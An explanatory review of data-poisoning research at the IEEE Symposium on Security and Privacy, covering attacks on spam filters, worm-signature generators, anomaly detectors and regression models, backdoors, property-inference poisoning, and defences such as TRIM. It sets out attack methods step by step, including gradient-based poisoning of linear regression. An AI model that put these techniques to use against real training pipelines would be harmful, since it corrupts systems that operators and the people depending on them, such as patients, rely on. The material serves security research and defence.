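# Data poisoning research at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy

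## What data poisoning is and how it first appeared at the Symposium

Data poisoning means tampering with the data a machine-learning model learns from so that the model serves the attacker's purpose. A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour comes from examples, called training data, instead of hand-written rules. Anyone who can add or alter examples has some influence over what the program does.

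Spam filters are a familiar example. A simple filter counts how often each word appears in mail that users marked as spam and in mail they kept, then uses those counts to score new messages. Its operator retrains it on recent mail to keep up with new tricks, but spammers write much of that mail. A spammer can therefore fill junk messages with words from ordinary correspondence. When recipients mark these messages as spam, the filter starts treating those words as signs of spam and sending genuine letters to the junk folder, until it is no longer worth using. Researchers built such an attack against Bayes-based spam filters in 2008, according to a report on attacks against machine learning by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025).

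The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (the Symposium) is a yearly computer-security conference that began in Oakland, California, in 1980. Its *Accepted Artifacts* page counts the May 2026 meeting in San Francisco as the 47th. That meeting's call for papers, *IEEE Security and Privacy Symposium 2026*, lists 33 topics, four of which concern machine learning: new attacks on learning systems, methods for their integrity and availability, the privacy of their data, and ways to verify such properties. Papers must have a clear application to security or privacy. Poisoning easily meets this requirement, because security products such as spam filters and intrusion detectors were among the first programs to learn from data sent partly by attackers. NIST dates the first known poisoning attack, against a tool for stopping network worms, to 2006.

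### What the attacker wants, knows and can change

Security researchers judge an attack against a threat model, a description of the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability. A claim to have poisoned a machine learning model means little without a threat model, because an attacker who can rewrite the whole training set can make the trained model do almost anything.

*Manipulating Machine Learning* (Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues, 2018), a Symposium paper on models that predict numbers, defines two of the three kinds of goal a poisoning attack can have. An availability attack makes predictions worse overall, as in the spam example, and amounts to a denial of service. An integrity attack causes chosen errors while other predictions stay normal, for example by making a spam filter let one swindler's mail through.

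The third goal, violating privacy, came later. *Property Inference from Poisoning* (Chase, Ghosh and Mahloujifar, 2021), the preprint of a 2022 Symposium paper, considers an attacker who poisons a model so that it reveals more about the rest of its training data. In its example, a group of small companies pool their email to train a shared spam filter. One company adds crafted messages, then queries the trained filter to find out whether its competitors' mail is mostly negative or positive in tone.

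All three differ from evasion, in which an attacker changes the input to a model without changing the model itself. For example, a spammer evades a trained filter by misspelling a word to get one message past it. If the spammer instead tampers with the data the filter will learn from next week, that is poisoning, and it affects everyone who uses the filter until the operator retrains it on better data.

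The attacker with the most knowledge is usually the white-box attacker, who knows the training data, the learning algorithm and even the finished model's internal numbers. The opposite term, "black-box", has different meanings in the 2018 and 2022 papers. In 2018, Jagielski and colleagues use it for an attacker who has never seen the training set but knows the learning algorithm and the features (the measured quantities that go into the model), and can collect similar data to practise on. "Substitute-data attack" describes this better, and NIST would class such an attacker as "gray-box". In 2022, Chase and colleagues use "black box" for an attacker with label-only access, who can query the finished model but sees only the predicted label each time, without the confidence score that many systems also return. Because the first meaning concerns what the attacker knows about the training data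 and the second concerns what the finished model returns, success under one is not evidence of success under the other.

An attacker's capability is mostly the number of points they can add to the training set. Papers report this in two ways that are easy to confuse. The poisoning ratio, which Jagielski and colleagues write as α, is the number of poisoned points divided by the number of clean ones, p/n. The poisoning rate is the number of poisoned points divided by the size of the whole training set, p/(n+p), which equals α/(1+α). (The 2018 paper also prints the rate as n/N, a slip for p/N, where N is the total.) With 5 clean points and 1 poisoned point, the ratio is 1/5, or 20%, and the rate is 1/6, or 16.7%. The difference is negligible at 1%, but with equal numbers of clean and poisoned points the ratio is 100% and the rate is 50%. Jagielski and colleagues note that earlier work rarely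 went above a rate of 20%, on the assumption that an attacker controls only a small part of a crowd of contributors or a stream of network traffic.

An attacker who supplies training data does not always control its labels. In the spam example, the recipients label the message, and the spammer predicts which label they will choose. NIST gives a similar case in malware detection, where anyone can submit a file to a shared analysis service, but antivirus tools label it as malicious or not.

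### Misleading a worm-signature generator

A network worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine by exploiting a software flaw. Firewalls stop known worms by matching traffic against signatures, which are byte patterns typical of one worm. In the mid-2000s, analysts wrote most signatures by hand, which was too slow for a fast outbreak, and a worm could scramble each copy of itself so that only a few bytes stayed constant. Polygraph, a system presented at the 2005 Symposium, generated signatures automatically. One component collected suspicious connections, or "flows", such as everything that reached a decoy machine. Another looked for byte strings that the flows had in common. Polygraph was designed to tolerate some innocent traffic among the suspicious flows, and the paper reports that it could cope when 80% of them were innocent.

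In *Misleading Worm Signature Generators Using Deliberate Noise Injection*, Perdisci, Dagon and colleagues (2006) tested noise designed by an attacker. Their worm sends one or two fake flows with every copy of itself. The attacker needs no access to the defender's machines. The fake flows resemble the worm and travel from the same source to the same target at about the same time, so whatever puts the worm into the pool of suspicious traffic will very likely put them there too.

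Polygraph built three types of signature, and the fakes had to spoil all of them. Two types, an unordered set of strings and an ordered list, depended on grouping similar flows. Polygraph grouped flows greedily, merging at each step the pair whose shared strings were rarest in normal traffic. Each fake repeated some random filler from its own copy of the worm and left out the bytes the worm needed to break in. A worm and its fake therefore shared more than two worms did, so Polygraph tended to merge them first, and the resulting signature described filler that the next copy would not contain.

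The Bayes signature, Polygraph's third type, gives each suspicious string a score and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. To attack it, Perdisci and colleagues picked strings that occur in a modest share of ordinary web requests, such as "Firefox/0.10.1" (12.2% of their sample), cut them into overlapping pieces and scattered the pieces through the fakes. Each piece received its own score, so an innocent request from a Firefox user was scored several times for the same string and could get a higher total than the worm. In one test with a single fake per worm, the highest threshold that still caught every worm also flagged 11.74% of innocent flows, and any higher threshold missed the worm completely.

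The team then ran the whole attack 45 times with one set of strings and 20 times with another. For each type of signature, the table gives the share of runs in which Polygraph produced no useful signature.

| Signature type | First set, one fake per worm | First set, two fakes | Second set, one fake | Second set, two fakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unordered strings | 73.3% | 88.9% | 65% | 95% |
| Ordered strings | 60.0% | 73.3% | 40% | 90% |
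| Bayes | 100% | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| All three at once | 44.4% | 62.2% | 20% | 85% |

The bottom row matters most because one working signature is enough to stop the worm. According to the paper's discussion, the attack succeeds "a majority of the times" at 50% noise, which is one fake per worm. This overstates the results, since the attack defeated all three signature types in 44.4% and 20% of runs at that level. It needed two fakes per worm to succeed in more than half of runs.

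The 50% figure also covers only the suspicious pool. Polygraph learned from a second pool of 100,459 innocent flows, which the attacker never touched. Across both pools, five fake flows are a poisoning rate of about 0.005%, but even a small amount of poisoned data can have a large effect when it is in the part of the data that the system relies on most.

NIST classifies this as a white-box attack. The worm's author must understand how Polygraph builds signatures and what ordinary web traffic looks like, but does not need to read the pool or the finished signatures. Perdisci and colleagues took their strings from the same academic network on which they tested, which probably made the attack somewhat easier than it would be for an outsider.

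Polygraph's software was not public, so Perdisci and colleagues rebuilt it from the published description and tested it with one web-server exploit and traffic from one network in late 2004. Their result shows that a system that tolerates 80% accidental noise can fail at a lower level when an opponent chooses the noise, but it does not establish a failure rate for other signature generators. Although the paper presents the attack as general, its argument about Nemean, the other generator it discusses at length, is based on a reading of Nemean's design, with no experiment. The team also concedes that a fairly simple repair, which would stop the same bytes from scoring twice, might weaken the Bayes part of the attack considerably. Their preferred remedy is a better check on what enters the suspicious pool.

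### Cleaning the training data of anomaly detectors

Two years later the Symposium published a defence for anomaly detectors, based on the same concern about what gets into the data. These detectors learn what normal traffic looks like and raise an alarm at anything else. Traffic recorded from a live network usually contains some attacks, which a detector trained on the recording treats as normal, and nobody can check millions of packets by hand. *Casting out Demons* (2008), by Cretu (cited in later papers as Cretu-Ciocarlie), Stavrou and colleagues, proposed cleaning the recording automatically. NIST credits the team with the first such procedure for unlabelled data.

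The method cuts a long recording of traffic into slices of about three hours and trains a separate small detector, a "micro-model", on each. Every micro-model labels every packet in another stretch of traffic as normal or abnormal. If the share of "abnormal" votes exceeds a threshold V, the method removes the packet. It trains the final detector on what remains. If an attack has contaminated a fraction c of the micro-models, the other 1 − c should still flag it, so the cleaning works as long as 1 − c is greater than V. With V at 0.35, an attack has to be present in at least 65% of the slices to avoid removal.

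The defense depends on that condition. Cretu and colleagues expected each attack to cluster in time, because outbreaks fade as defenders patch or disconnect infected machines. In 2018, Jagielski and colleagues described this as assuming that the attacker controls only the data from a limited time window. Such an attacker can send any traffic to the monitored machine, but cannot keep doing so for weeks.

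Within that window, cleaning the training data improved detection. The team recorded 500 hours of traffic at three hosts, used 300 hours for the micro-models and 100 for the final detector, and tested on the remaining 100. Anagram, a detector that looks at short runs of bytes, caught none of the attacks at any host when it trained on the raw recording, and all of them after cleaning. False alarms rose to between 0.10% and 0.34% of packets. At the busiest host, 0.10% of about 775,000 packets is about 775 false alarms, compared with 99 real attack packets. A second detector, Payl, gained less. Its detection rate after cleaning was 61% to 87%, and its false alarm rate rose at two of the three hosts, in one case from 0.84% to 6.64%.

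These figures slightly overstate the method's performance, because the team reported them at the threshold that gave the best detection. The attacks in the recording were also ordinary break-in attempts against web-forum software, and nobody had timed them to corrupt a detector. A separate experiment gives better evidence about an opponent who knows of the cleaning and plans around it. The team placed one attack packet in every slice and in the data for the final detector. Anagram's detection rate fell from 100% to between 29% and 38%, while its false alarms hardly changed, so an operator would have had little reason to suspect anything.

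Cretu and colleagues responded by having each site share a model of the traffic it has thrown out, so that the others can remove anything that matches from their own training data. This brought detection back to 100%. A quick version took 14 seconds at the busiest host but raised false alarms; a slower one took about 33 minutes and did not. However, only one host at a time was under attack in these tests, and the other two had already recognised the planted packets. Cretu and colleagues argue that poisoning every site at once would take unusual resources, which is plausible for the networks they had in mind, but they did not test it. They also left aside the possibility that a dishonest partner shares false models. The study shows that voting across time can remove short-lived contamination from two detectors at three hosts, but that the defence against a patient attacker needs help from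 a site the attacker has not reached.

### Backdoors

A backdoor is a hidden trigger that a poisoner trains into a model. The model gives normal outputs for inputs without the trigger and the attacker's chosen output for inputs that carry it. NIST names BadNets (2017) as the first backdoor attack. BadNets added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels to a chosen class, after which the classifier put any image with the patch into that class. The attacker has to alter the training data and later, when the model is in use, place the trigger in an input. Backdoors have since become a large part of the Symposium's programme, from Neural Cleanse (2019), a method for finding and removing them in neural networks, to the detection papers of 2025.

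## Laboratory experiments on poisoning regression models

The attacks described so far, on worm signatures, anomaly detectors and image classifiers, make a program put things in the wrong category. A regression model predicts a number, such as a house price or a drug dose, so a poisoned one can be wrong by any amount. Jagielski and colleagues presented their 2018 Symposium paper as the first systematic study of poisoning attacks and defences for linear regression, one of the simplest and most widely used regression models.

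Linear regression predicts a value f(x) = w·x + b: it multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results, and adds a constant. Training chooses w and b to minimise a loss, which is the mean squared error (MSE, the average squared gap between predicted and true values) plus, in some versions, a penalty on large weights. Ordinary least squares has no penalty. Ridge regression penalises the squares of the weights, LASSO penalises their absolute values, and elastic net mixes the two. Jagielski and colleagues worked with all four but reported mainly on ridge and LASSO.

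Because the loss squares each error, one distant point can shift the fitted line a lot. Suppose five clean points lie on y = x, at x = 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and an attacker adds the point (1, 0). The least-squares line becomes y = 0.125 + 0.5x, and the MSE on the five clean points rises from zero to 0.047.

### The attack as two nested problems

The 2018 paper models an availability attack as two nested optimisation problems. The defender solves the inner problem by finding the parameters θ = (w, b) that minimise the loss L on the clean and poisoned points together. The attacker solves the outer problem by choosing the poisoned points so that the resulting θ gives the largest possible error W on clean data. The outer problem is difficult because the defender's fit changes every time the attacker moves a point.

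The attack uses gradient ascent, which repeatedly moves each poisoned point in the direction that raises W fastest:

1. Copy random points from the training set and replace each response y, which is scaled to lie between 0 and 1, with either 1 − y or 1 − y rounded to 0 or 1.
2. Fit the model to the clean and poisoned data.
3. Take one poisoned point, calculate how W would change if it moved, move it as far as W keeps rising, and refit the model.
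4. Do the same for the other poisoned points, and repeat the whole cycle until W stops changing.

The calculation in step 3 is the hard part. A poisoned point z affects W only through the fitted parameters, so the attacker needs to know how θ changes when z moves. At the fitted θ, the gradient of the training loss is zero, and it must be zero again after the point moves and the defender refits. Differentiating this condition with respect to z gives

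∂θ/∂z = −(∂²L/∂θ²)⁻¹ · ∂²L/∂θ∂z

The chain rule then combines this with the effect of θ on W. For linear regression every term has an exact formula, while neural networks need approximations.

Earlier attacks of this kind targeted classifiers and moved only the features x, because a label such as "spam" cannot change gradually. In regression, the attacker can also adjust the response y. Suppose the attacker in the example copies the clean point (0.75, 0.75) and inverts its response to 0.25. If only x can move, the best position is (1, 0.25), which gives an MSE of 0.026. Lowering y to 0 as well raises the MSE to 0.047. The point's position along x also matters, since a poisoned point at (0.5, 0) lowers the line slightly without tilting it and gives an MSE of only 0.007.

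The benefit of changing y is harder to isolate on real data. The table lists the MSE under LASSO at a 20% poisoning rate for the combinations Jagielski and colleagues reported.

| Starting response | What the attacker moves | Where the attacker measures W | Loans | House prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − y | x | Training data | 0.027 | 0.054 |
| 1 − y, rounded | x | Training data | 0.033 | 0.172 |
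| 1 − y | x and y | Training data | 0.029 | 0.052 |
| 1 − y, rounded | x and y | Training data | 0.032 | 0.172 |
| 1 − y | x and y | Validation data | not given | 0.369 |
| 1 − y, rounded | x and y | Validation data | 0.0376 | not given |

The top row is the baseline, which the team adapted from a 2015 attack on classifiers. The best house-price attack produced 6.83 times the baseline's error, the largest improvement in the paper. Moving y made almost no difference when the attacker measured W on the training data. The error rose sharply only when the attacker both moved y and measured W on separate validation data. The table has no row for validation data with y fixed, so it does not show how much of the gain came from moving y. For ridge regression on the loan data, the most effective attack did not move y.

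Jagielski and colleagues use the name OptP for whichever combination did the most damage to a given model and data set. They also built a faster attack, StatP, which needs no gradients. StatP estimates the mean and covariance of the training data, draws points from a normal distribution with those values, and rounds every feature to 0 or 1, because the most harmful points tend to lie near the corners of the allowed range. It then queries the trained model at each point and sets the response to the extreme opposite the prediction. The attacker needs the model's predictions and rough statistics about the data, but not the training set or the learning algorithm.

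### How much damage the attacks did

The experiments used three public data sets. One contained health records of patients taking warfarin, a blood thinner whose dose the model had to predict. Another was used to predict interest rates on loans from the Lending Club website, and the third to predict the sale prices of houses. The team took 1,400 records from each and split them equally between training, validation and testing. They varied the poisoning rate from 4% to 20% and averaged the results over five runs.

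OptP raised the error to as much as 155.7 times that of the clean model. The attacks had less effect on the loan data, which a linear model fitted poorly even before poisoning. The house data had 275 features and only about 467 training records, which probably made models trained on it easier to distort.

StatP was usually weaker than OptP, although it did 11% more damage to LASSO on the loan data. It was also far quicker, generating its poisoning points for the house data in about a tenth of a second, while OptP took 337 seconds for ridge regression and 408 for LASSO.

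The team also tried substitute-data attacks, in which the poison was prepared on similar records instead of the real training data. In ten of twelve comparisons, the error was between 0.89 and 1.30 times that of the same attack prepared on the real data. The two exceptions were both OptP attacks on house prices, where the ratio was 1.78 for LASSO and 0.48 for ridge. Hiding the training set therefore gave little protection in most of these tests, although the substitute records came from the same source as the real ones.

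To show what such errors could mean in practice, Jagielski and colleagues calculated how much OptP changed each patient's predicted warfarin dose at a 20% poisoning rate.

| Quantile of patients | Change in dose, ridge | Change in dose, LASSO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 31.54% | 37.20% |
| 0.25 | 87.50% | 93.49% |
| 0.5 | 150.99% | 139.31% |
| 0.75 | 274.18% | 224.08% |
| 0.9 | 459.63% | 358.89% |

Each row gives a quantile, so under LASSO half of the patients had their dose changed by at least 139%, and a tenth by at least 359%. The paper's summary incorrectly gives 139% as the average and 359% as the maximum. Even at a poisoning rate of 8%, half of the doses changed by about 75% or more. These are predictions from a laboratory model, and a doctor would probably notice many of the larger changes before prescribing.

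### The TRIM defence

TRIM, the defence in the same paper, tries to train on only the n points that a single model fits best, where n is the number of clean points. Checking every set of n points would take far too long, so TRIM starts by fitting a model to n random points. It then measures the model's error on every point in the full data set, keeps the n points with the smallest errors, and refits, repeating these steps until the loss stops falling. TRIM must stop eventually because the loss never rises between rounds and there are only finitely many sets of n points. In the experiments, it took a few dozen rounds at most.

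In the earlier example, n is 5 and the full data set has six points. Suppose TRIM's random start leaves out (0, 0). The first fit is about y = 0.294 + 0.294x. The poisoned point (1, 0) has the largest error, 0.588, so TRIM drops it and restores (0, 0). The next fit is y = x, so the attack fails.

TRIM does worse if it starts by leaving out the clean point (1, 1). The first fit is then y = 0.2 + 0.2x. Its largest error is 0.6, at (1, 1), while the error at the poisoned point is only 0.4, so TRIM leaves out (1, 1) again and stops. The MSE on the clean points is 0.12, more than twice the 0.047 of a model with no defence. TRIM recovers the correct line from the other five possible starts.

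The paper proves a guarantee for the global optimum, the n-point set with the lowest loss. The attacker has added αn points, where α is the poisoning ratio.

- The n clean points are one of the sets TRIM could choose, so the loss of the best set is no higher than the clean model's loss.
- The best set contains at most αn poisoned points, so it contains at least (1 − α)n clean ones.
- The squared errors of those clean points add up to no more than the squared errors of the whole set. Dividing by (1 − α)n instead of n therefore gives an MSE of at most 1/(1 − α) times the clean model's loss.

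Jagielski and colleagues give the factor as 1.25, which is its value at a poisoning ratio of 20%. Their experiments went up to a poisoning rate of 20%. That rate is equivalent to a ratio of 25%, which gives a factor of 1.33.

The guarantee has two limits. TRIM may stop before it reaches the global optimum, as in the second run of the example, and then the bound need not hold. The bound also does not cover the remaining αn clean points. With 467 clean training records and a poisoning rate of 20%, it leaves out about 117 of them. Jagielski and colleagues argue that the error on all the clean data should be close to the error on the covered part when α is small. This would be reasonable if the covered points were a random sample, but TRIM kept them because they fitted well. If the uncovered records were mostly those of patients who need unusually high doses, the model could be badly wrong for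 those patients without breaking the guarantee.

In the experiments, TRIM did much better than guaranteed. Its MSE was within 1% of the clean model's for every model and data set except LASSO on house prices, where it was 6.42% lower. Older methods were unreliable. Huber regression, which gives large errors less weight than squaring does, made ridge models as much as 3.28 times worse than no defence. RANSAC, which fits random samples and rejects those with too many outliers, reduced the damage but still left an error 4.66 times the clean model's.

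### Later tests of TRIM

The experiments cannot support the claim in the paper's abstract that TRIM is "highly resilient against all poisoning attacks". TRIM was given the exact number of poisoned points, which a real defender would not know. The main tests also used OptP, which chooses points to harm a model trained on all the data. An attacker who expected TRIM would include it in the inner problem of the attack's optimization and look for points that survive the trimming.

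In *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses*, Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger (2020) tested how TRIM's performance depends on its guess of the poisoning rate. They poisoned the three 2018 data sets at 4% and ran TRIM with guesses from 0% to 10%. The error was lowest when the guess was correct. Guessing too low left poison in the data, and guessing too high removed useful clean points. Their alternative, iTrim, runs TRIM with increasing guesses and measures the error on the points it keeps. This error falls steeply while poison remains and then levels off, and iTrim uses the guess at which the leveling off begins. Across 26 data sets, both defenses helped, but iTrim did better than TRIM with a fixed guess of 14%.

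Müller and colleagues also tested whether the attacks worked on other kinds of model. StatP barely affected a neural network, whose MSE rose from 0.051 to 0.055 with 10% poison. Their explanation is that real records seldom lie in the corners where StatP puts its points, so a flexible model can fit both. They therefore designed Flip, which takes real records from a substitute data set and moves only the response to the opposite extreme. On the warfarin data, 2% poison from Flip raised the typical model's average error from 8.49 to 11.07 and reduced the number of patients with an acceptable predicted dose by 21%. An average contributor to that data set supplied 1.7% of its records, so one hospital could plausibly carry out the attack. iTrim brought the error back down to 8.51, but Huber regression alone kept it at 8.46, so Flip was much easier to defend against than OptP.

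Oprea, one of the 2018 team, also co-authored the other follow-up, *With Great Dispersion Comes Greater Resilience* (Wen, Zhao and colleagues, 2020). It introduced Nopt, an attack that maximises the loss on the clean and poisoned points together. Nopt produced a higher MSE than the 2018 attack in all 16 comparisons at a 20% rate. This may overstate its advantage, because the paper describes the effect in terms of error on the training data, some of which could come from the poisoned points themselves. TRIM still performed well against Nopt.

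Wen and colleagues criticised TRIM mainly for its running time, which they said could grow exponentially with the size of the data. They based this on the number of possible sets of n points, which Jagielski and colleagues had already given as an upper limit on the number of rounds. The argument does not show that any data set would take that long, and Wen and colleagues list an average time of 0.021 seconds for TRIM.

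Wen and colleagues' replacement defence, Proda, fits a line to each of many small random groups of points, so that at least one group is almost certain to contain no poison. For each line, it then selects the n nearest points, and it keeps the set with the lowest error. At a 20% poisoning rate, groups of 50 points require about 807,000 fits, which they estimate would take 807 seconds. Each group must also have more points than the data has features. With all 275 house-price features, the formula gives more than 10²⁷ groups, and Wen and colleagues used only three to eight features when testing defences. They also measured success by the error on the points each defence had kept, which was about 10⁻¹⁹ for one data set. That error can be tiny even if the model predicts new cases badly, so the praise for Proda and the good result for TRIM against Nopt are not strong evidence about accuracy on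 new data.

The 2020 papers left open how well TRIM would work against an attacker who tries to avoid detection. Hammoudeh (2023), in *Certified and Forensic Defenses against Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, judged that attackers who adapt can easily evade most defences supported only by experiments, and developed defences for regression with provable guarantees. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*. Their attacker knows the training data and the model but not the defence, and balances damage against the risk of detection. The more weight the attacker gives to stealth, the closer the poisoned points stay to the normal scatter of clean points around the line. Each point then does less harm, so the attacker uses more of them. The team tested poisoning rates of up to 45%, arguing that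 an attacker who can break into one sensor can often break into many of the same make.

In a synthetic example, TRIM began to miss poisoned points when the poisoning rate reached about 24%, even though it knew how many there were. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues think the poison pulled the line so far that clean points had the larger errors, as in the failed run above. On four real data sets, most defences made predictions worse than no defence when the attacker put most weight on stealth. However, the team put TRIM at a disadvantage by setting the defences to reject 40% of the data whatever the true poisoning rate. With 5% poison, TRIM would have discarded more than a third of the clean points even if it had found every poisoned one. The real-data results therefore mix the effect of stealth with the effect of a wrong rejection rate. The synthetic example avoids that problem, but TRIM began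 to fail there only at a poisoning rate above 20%, the highest tested in the 2018 experiments.

The same team's defence, BayesClean, does not need a guess. It estimates how uncertain the model is about each prediction and rejects points that fall too far outside that range. It did better than most of the alternatives when more than about 20% to 30% of the data was poisoned, and about as well as them at low rates.

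In some uses of regression, poisoned data is hard to detect even if the attacker makes no extra effort to hide it. One example is a learned index, a database component that uses many small linear regressions to predict a record's location from its key. According to *Mathematical Foundations of Poisoning Attacks on Linear Regression over Cumulative Distribution Functions* (2026), the harmful keys sit right next to legitimate ones, so methods that look for outliers, such as Huber regression and RANSAC, have few outliers to detect. Poisoning made lookups take up to 1.6 times as long. The paper proves an upper bound on the damage to each regression, but leaves a defence suited to learned indexes for future work.

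## A proof and experiments on making models leak facts about their training data

Unlike the attacks on regression, which work by making predictions wrong, privacy poisoning has to leave most predictions right, because the attacker needs the owner to deploy the model and let others query it. In Chase and colleagues' example, companies pool their mail to train a spam filter, and one of them wants to know what share of its competitors' mail is negative in tone. A run of negative mail near the end of a financial quarter could mean that a competitor is doing badly.

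Property inference means learning a statistic of the whole training set, such as the share of negative emails, from the trained model. Earlier property inference attacks on neural networks used the model's weights and did not tamper with the training data. Chase and colleagues added poisoning and needed only the labels the model predicts. Their figures below come from the January 2021 preprint. The 2022 proceedings version adds image data and larger networks. It lists Mahloujifar as first author, so later papers cite the work as Mahloujifar et al.

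The preprint defines the attacker's success through a game in which both players know two candidate shares, t₀ and the larger t₁, and the attacker has to find out which is true.

1. The model's owner secretly picks t₀ or t₁ at random and collects (1 − p)n clean records from a population in which that share has the property.
2. The attacker, who has not seen the clean records, submits pn poisoned ones, so p is the poisoning rate.
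3. The owner trains a model on all n records.
4. The attacker queries the model as often as it likes and sees only the predicted labels.
5. The attacker names one of the two shares. A blind guess is right half the time.

The attacker also knows the learning algorithm and the features, and can collect sample records with and without the property. These assumptions are realistic for a partner in a joint project, who would normally be told how the data will be processed and already has both kinds of mail. Training the model under encryption would not stop the attack, because encryption keeps each company's data secret from the others but cannot check that the data is genuine.

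### How the poison makes a label depend on the share

The attacker takes records that have the property, here a negative tone, and labels them all 1, meaning spam. The model then learns to associate negative tone with spam. This association is weaker when the training data contains more unpoisoned negative messages, and the attacker wants to learn how many there are.

Suppose the filter trains on 1,000 messages at a poisoning rate of 10%, and either 30% or 70% of the clean messages are negative. Suppose also, to keep the arithmetic simple, that 37.5% of the clean negative messages are spam.

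| | 30% negative | 70% negative |
|---|---|---|
| Clean negative messages | 270 | 630 |
| Of these, spam | about 101 | about 236 |
| Poisoned negative messages, all labelled spam | 100 | 100 |
| Share of all negative messages labelled spam | 201 of 370, or 54% | 336 of 730, or 46% |

An accurate classifier predicts the more likely label, so it will label a negative message spam in the first case and legitimate in the second. A single prediction therefore reveals the share. Without the poison, the classifier would have labeled the message legitimate in both cases.

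In general, if a point with the property originally had a probability q of carrying label 1, and a share t of the clean data has the property, poisoning changes the probability to

q′ = (p + t(1 − p)q) / (p + t(1 − p))

The attacker needs points whose label is uncertain and leans slightly away from the label on the poison. With the numbers above, q must lie between about 31% and 42%. A message with q at 50% is classified as spam under either share, and one at 20% as legitimate.

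### What the theorem guarantees

Chase and colleagues prove that the attack works under two conditions. First, the learner must be nearly optimal, with an error on new data that is almost always within a small amount ε of the lowest error any classifier could achieve, whether or not the data contains poison. Second, more than 2ε/τ of the population must be uncertain points that have the property and fall inside the useful range, where τ is a safety margin from the range's edges. The attacker then identifies the right share with probability at least 1 − 2δ, where δ is the chance that the learner misses its accuracy target.

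Better generalisation (accuracy on data the model has not seen) helps the attacker because an accurate learner has to respond to the poison. If it kept predicting the less likely label for many of the uncertain points, its error would exceed the optimum by more than ε. A less accurate learner could fail to pick up the shift and so leak nothing. It is unusual for better generalisation to help an attacker, since privacy leaks more often result from overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples.

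According to the preprint's abstract, there is a proof that the attack can always succeed if the learning algorithm generalises well. The abstract omits the condition on uncertain points, which is demanding. With the same shares and poisoning rate, τ set to half of its largest possible value, and a learner whose error is within 0.1 percentage points of the optimum, the condition requires more than 8% of the whole population to have both the property and a q between about 34% and 39%. Many real data sets probably don't meet this condition. The theorem explains why the leak exists, but experiments are needed to show that it matters in practice.

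### The attack in practice

A real attacker does not know q for each point and cannot assume the learner is optimal. In the practical attack, the attacker gets around both problems by first trying the attack on its own models.

The attacker first chooses poisoned records that have the property if it is rare, or lack it if it is common, because a false rule is easier to teach when few honest records contradict it. The attacker then gives them all whichever label is less common for records of that kind.

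To find uncertain points, the attacker trains a collection of models on sample data and keeps the points for which between 30% and 70% of the models predict label 1. This range is wider than the one in the theorem to allow for errors in the estimate.

The attacker then trains shadow models, which are practice copies of the target. The attacker trains half of them on data with share t₀ and half on data with share t₁, and adds the chosen poison to the training data of both groups. The attacker then sends the same queries to every shadow model and fits a simple linear model to distinguish the two groups by their answers. Fitting this model also identifies which queries are informative. Finally, the attacker sends the queries to the real model and feeds its answers to the linear model, which outputs a guess of t₀ or t₁.

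### Results on census records and email

Chase and colleagues tested the attack on two public data sets. The Census data has 299,285 records from US surveys in 1994 and 1995, and the task was to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The Enron data has 33,717 emails, and the task was to sort them into spam and legitimate mail. Most target models were logistic regressions, a simple type of classifier, trained on 1,000 census records or 2,000 emails. The attacker sent 1,000 queries to the census models and 500 to the email models.

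The properties included gender and race, which are columns in the census data, and negative tone, which is determined by the words in each email and has no column of its own. The team also added a column of random zeros and ones to each data set. These values are unrelated to income or spam, so an ideal model would ignore them.

For the census data, the preprint compares the attack with a 2018 attack by Ganju and colleagues, which reads the weights of a neural network and uses no poison. The table gives the share of correct guesses.

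| Property and candidate shares | Reads weights, no poison | Labels only, no poison | Labels only, 3% or 5% poison | Labels only, 10% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random column, 5% or 15% | 52% | 50% | 100% (5% poison) | 100% |
| Women, 40% or 60% | 96% | 61% | 99% (3% poison) | 100% |
| Black people, 10% or 25% | 95% | 55% | 97% (5% poison) | 98% |

With labels alone and no poison, the attacker did little better than chance. With a few dozen poisoned records among 1,000, the attacker did better than one who could see the weights but added no poison. The random column is the most striking case, because it was no use for predicting labels until the poison linked it to them. On the Enron data, the attack also passed 90% accuracy with about 10% poison, both for the random column (30% or 70%) and for negative tone (5% or 10%).

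The poisoned attack was also faster, taking 161 seconds on the gender test, compared with 1,533 for the 2018 attack. It needed 50 to 100 shadow models in these comparisons, while the 2018 attack used 1,000, which probably accounts for much of the difference.

The set-up favoured the attacker in two ways. The attacker had to choose between only two candidate shares, which is much easier than estimating an unknown share. Its practice data also came from the same source as the victim's, since the team set aside about a third of each data set for the shadow models. A company's mail may differ from its competitors' in ways that would make the shadow models less accurate stand-ins for the victim's model.

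The experiments support the theorem's link between generalisation and leakage, though not conclusively. On the census data, the attack was 100% accurate against a neural network with one small hidden layer but 81% accurate against one with five, which has more parameters and generalises less well from 1,000 records. Accuracy rose to 92% when the five-layer network was trained on 10,000 records. However, the team also raised the number of shadow models from 600 to 1,000 for that run, so the larger training set may not explain all of the improvement.

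Adding more poison did not always help the attack. When the target was negative tone, accuracy peaked and then declined within the tested range of 0% to 20% poison. For the random column in the Enron data, the decline began at about 30%. At the extreme, a model trained only on poison contains no information about the clean data. According to the formula, for shares of 30% and 70%, the range of useful points starts to narrow at a poisoning rate of about 23% and is empty at about 41%, which fits the Enron result. An attacker therefore has to choose the amount of poison carefully.

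### Possible defences

Differential privacy is the standard protection against models that reveal too much about individuals. It adds randomness to training so that including or leaving out any one record barely changes the probability of any outcome. A property-inference attacker, however, wants to learn about many records at once. In the email example, moving from 30% to 70% negative means changing 360 of the 900 clean messages. Even if the guarantee limits the effect of each record to a factor of 1.1, which is very strict, the limit for 360 records is 1.1³⁶⁰, or roughly 8 × 10¹⁴, which is too large to offer any protection.

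A differentially private model might still leak less in practice, because the added randomness makes it less accurate and the attack depends on accuracy. Chase and colleagues believe this is the only way differential privacy could help, and that it would also make the model less accurate on honest data. The preprint includes no experiment testing this.

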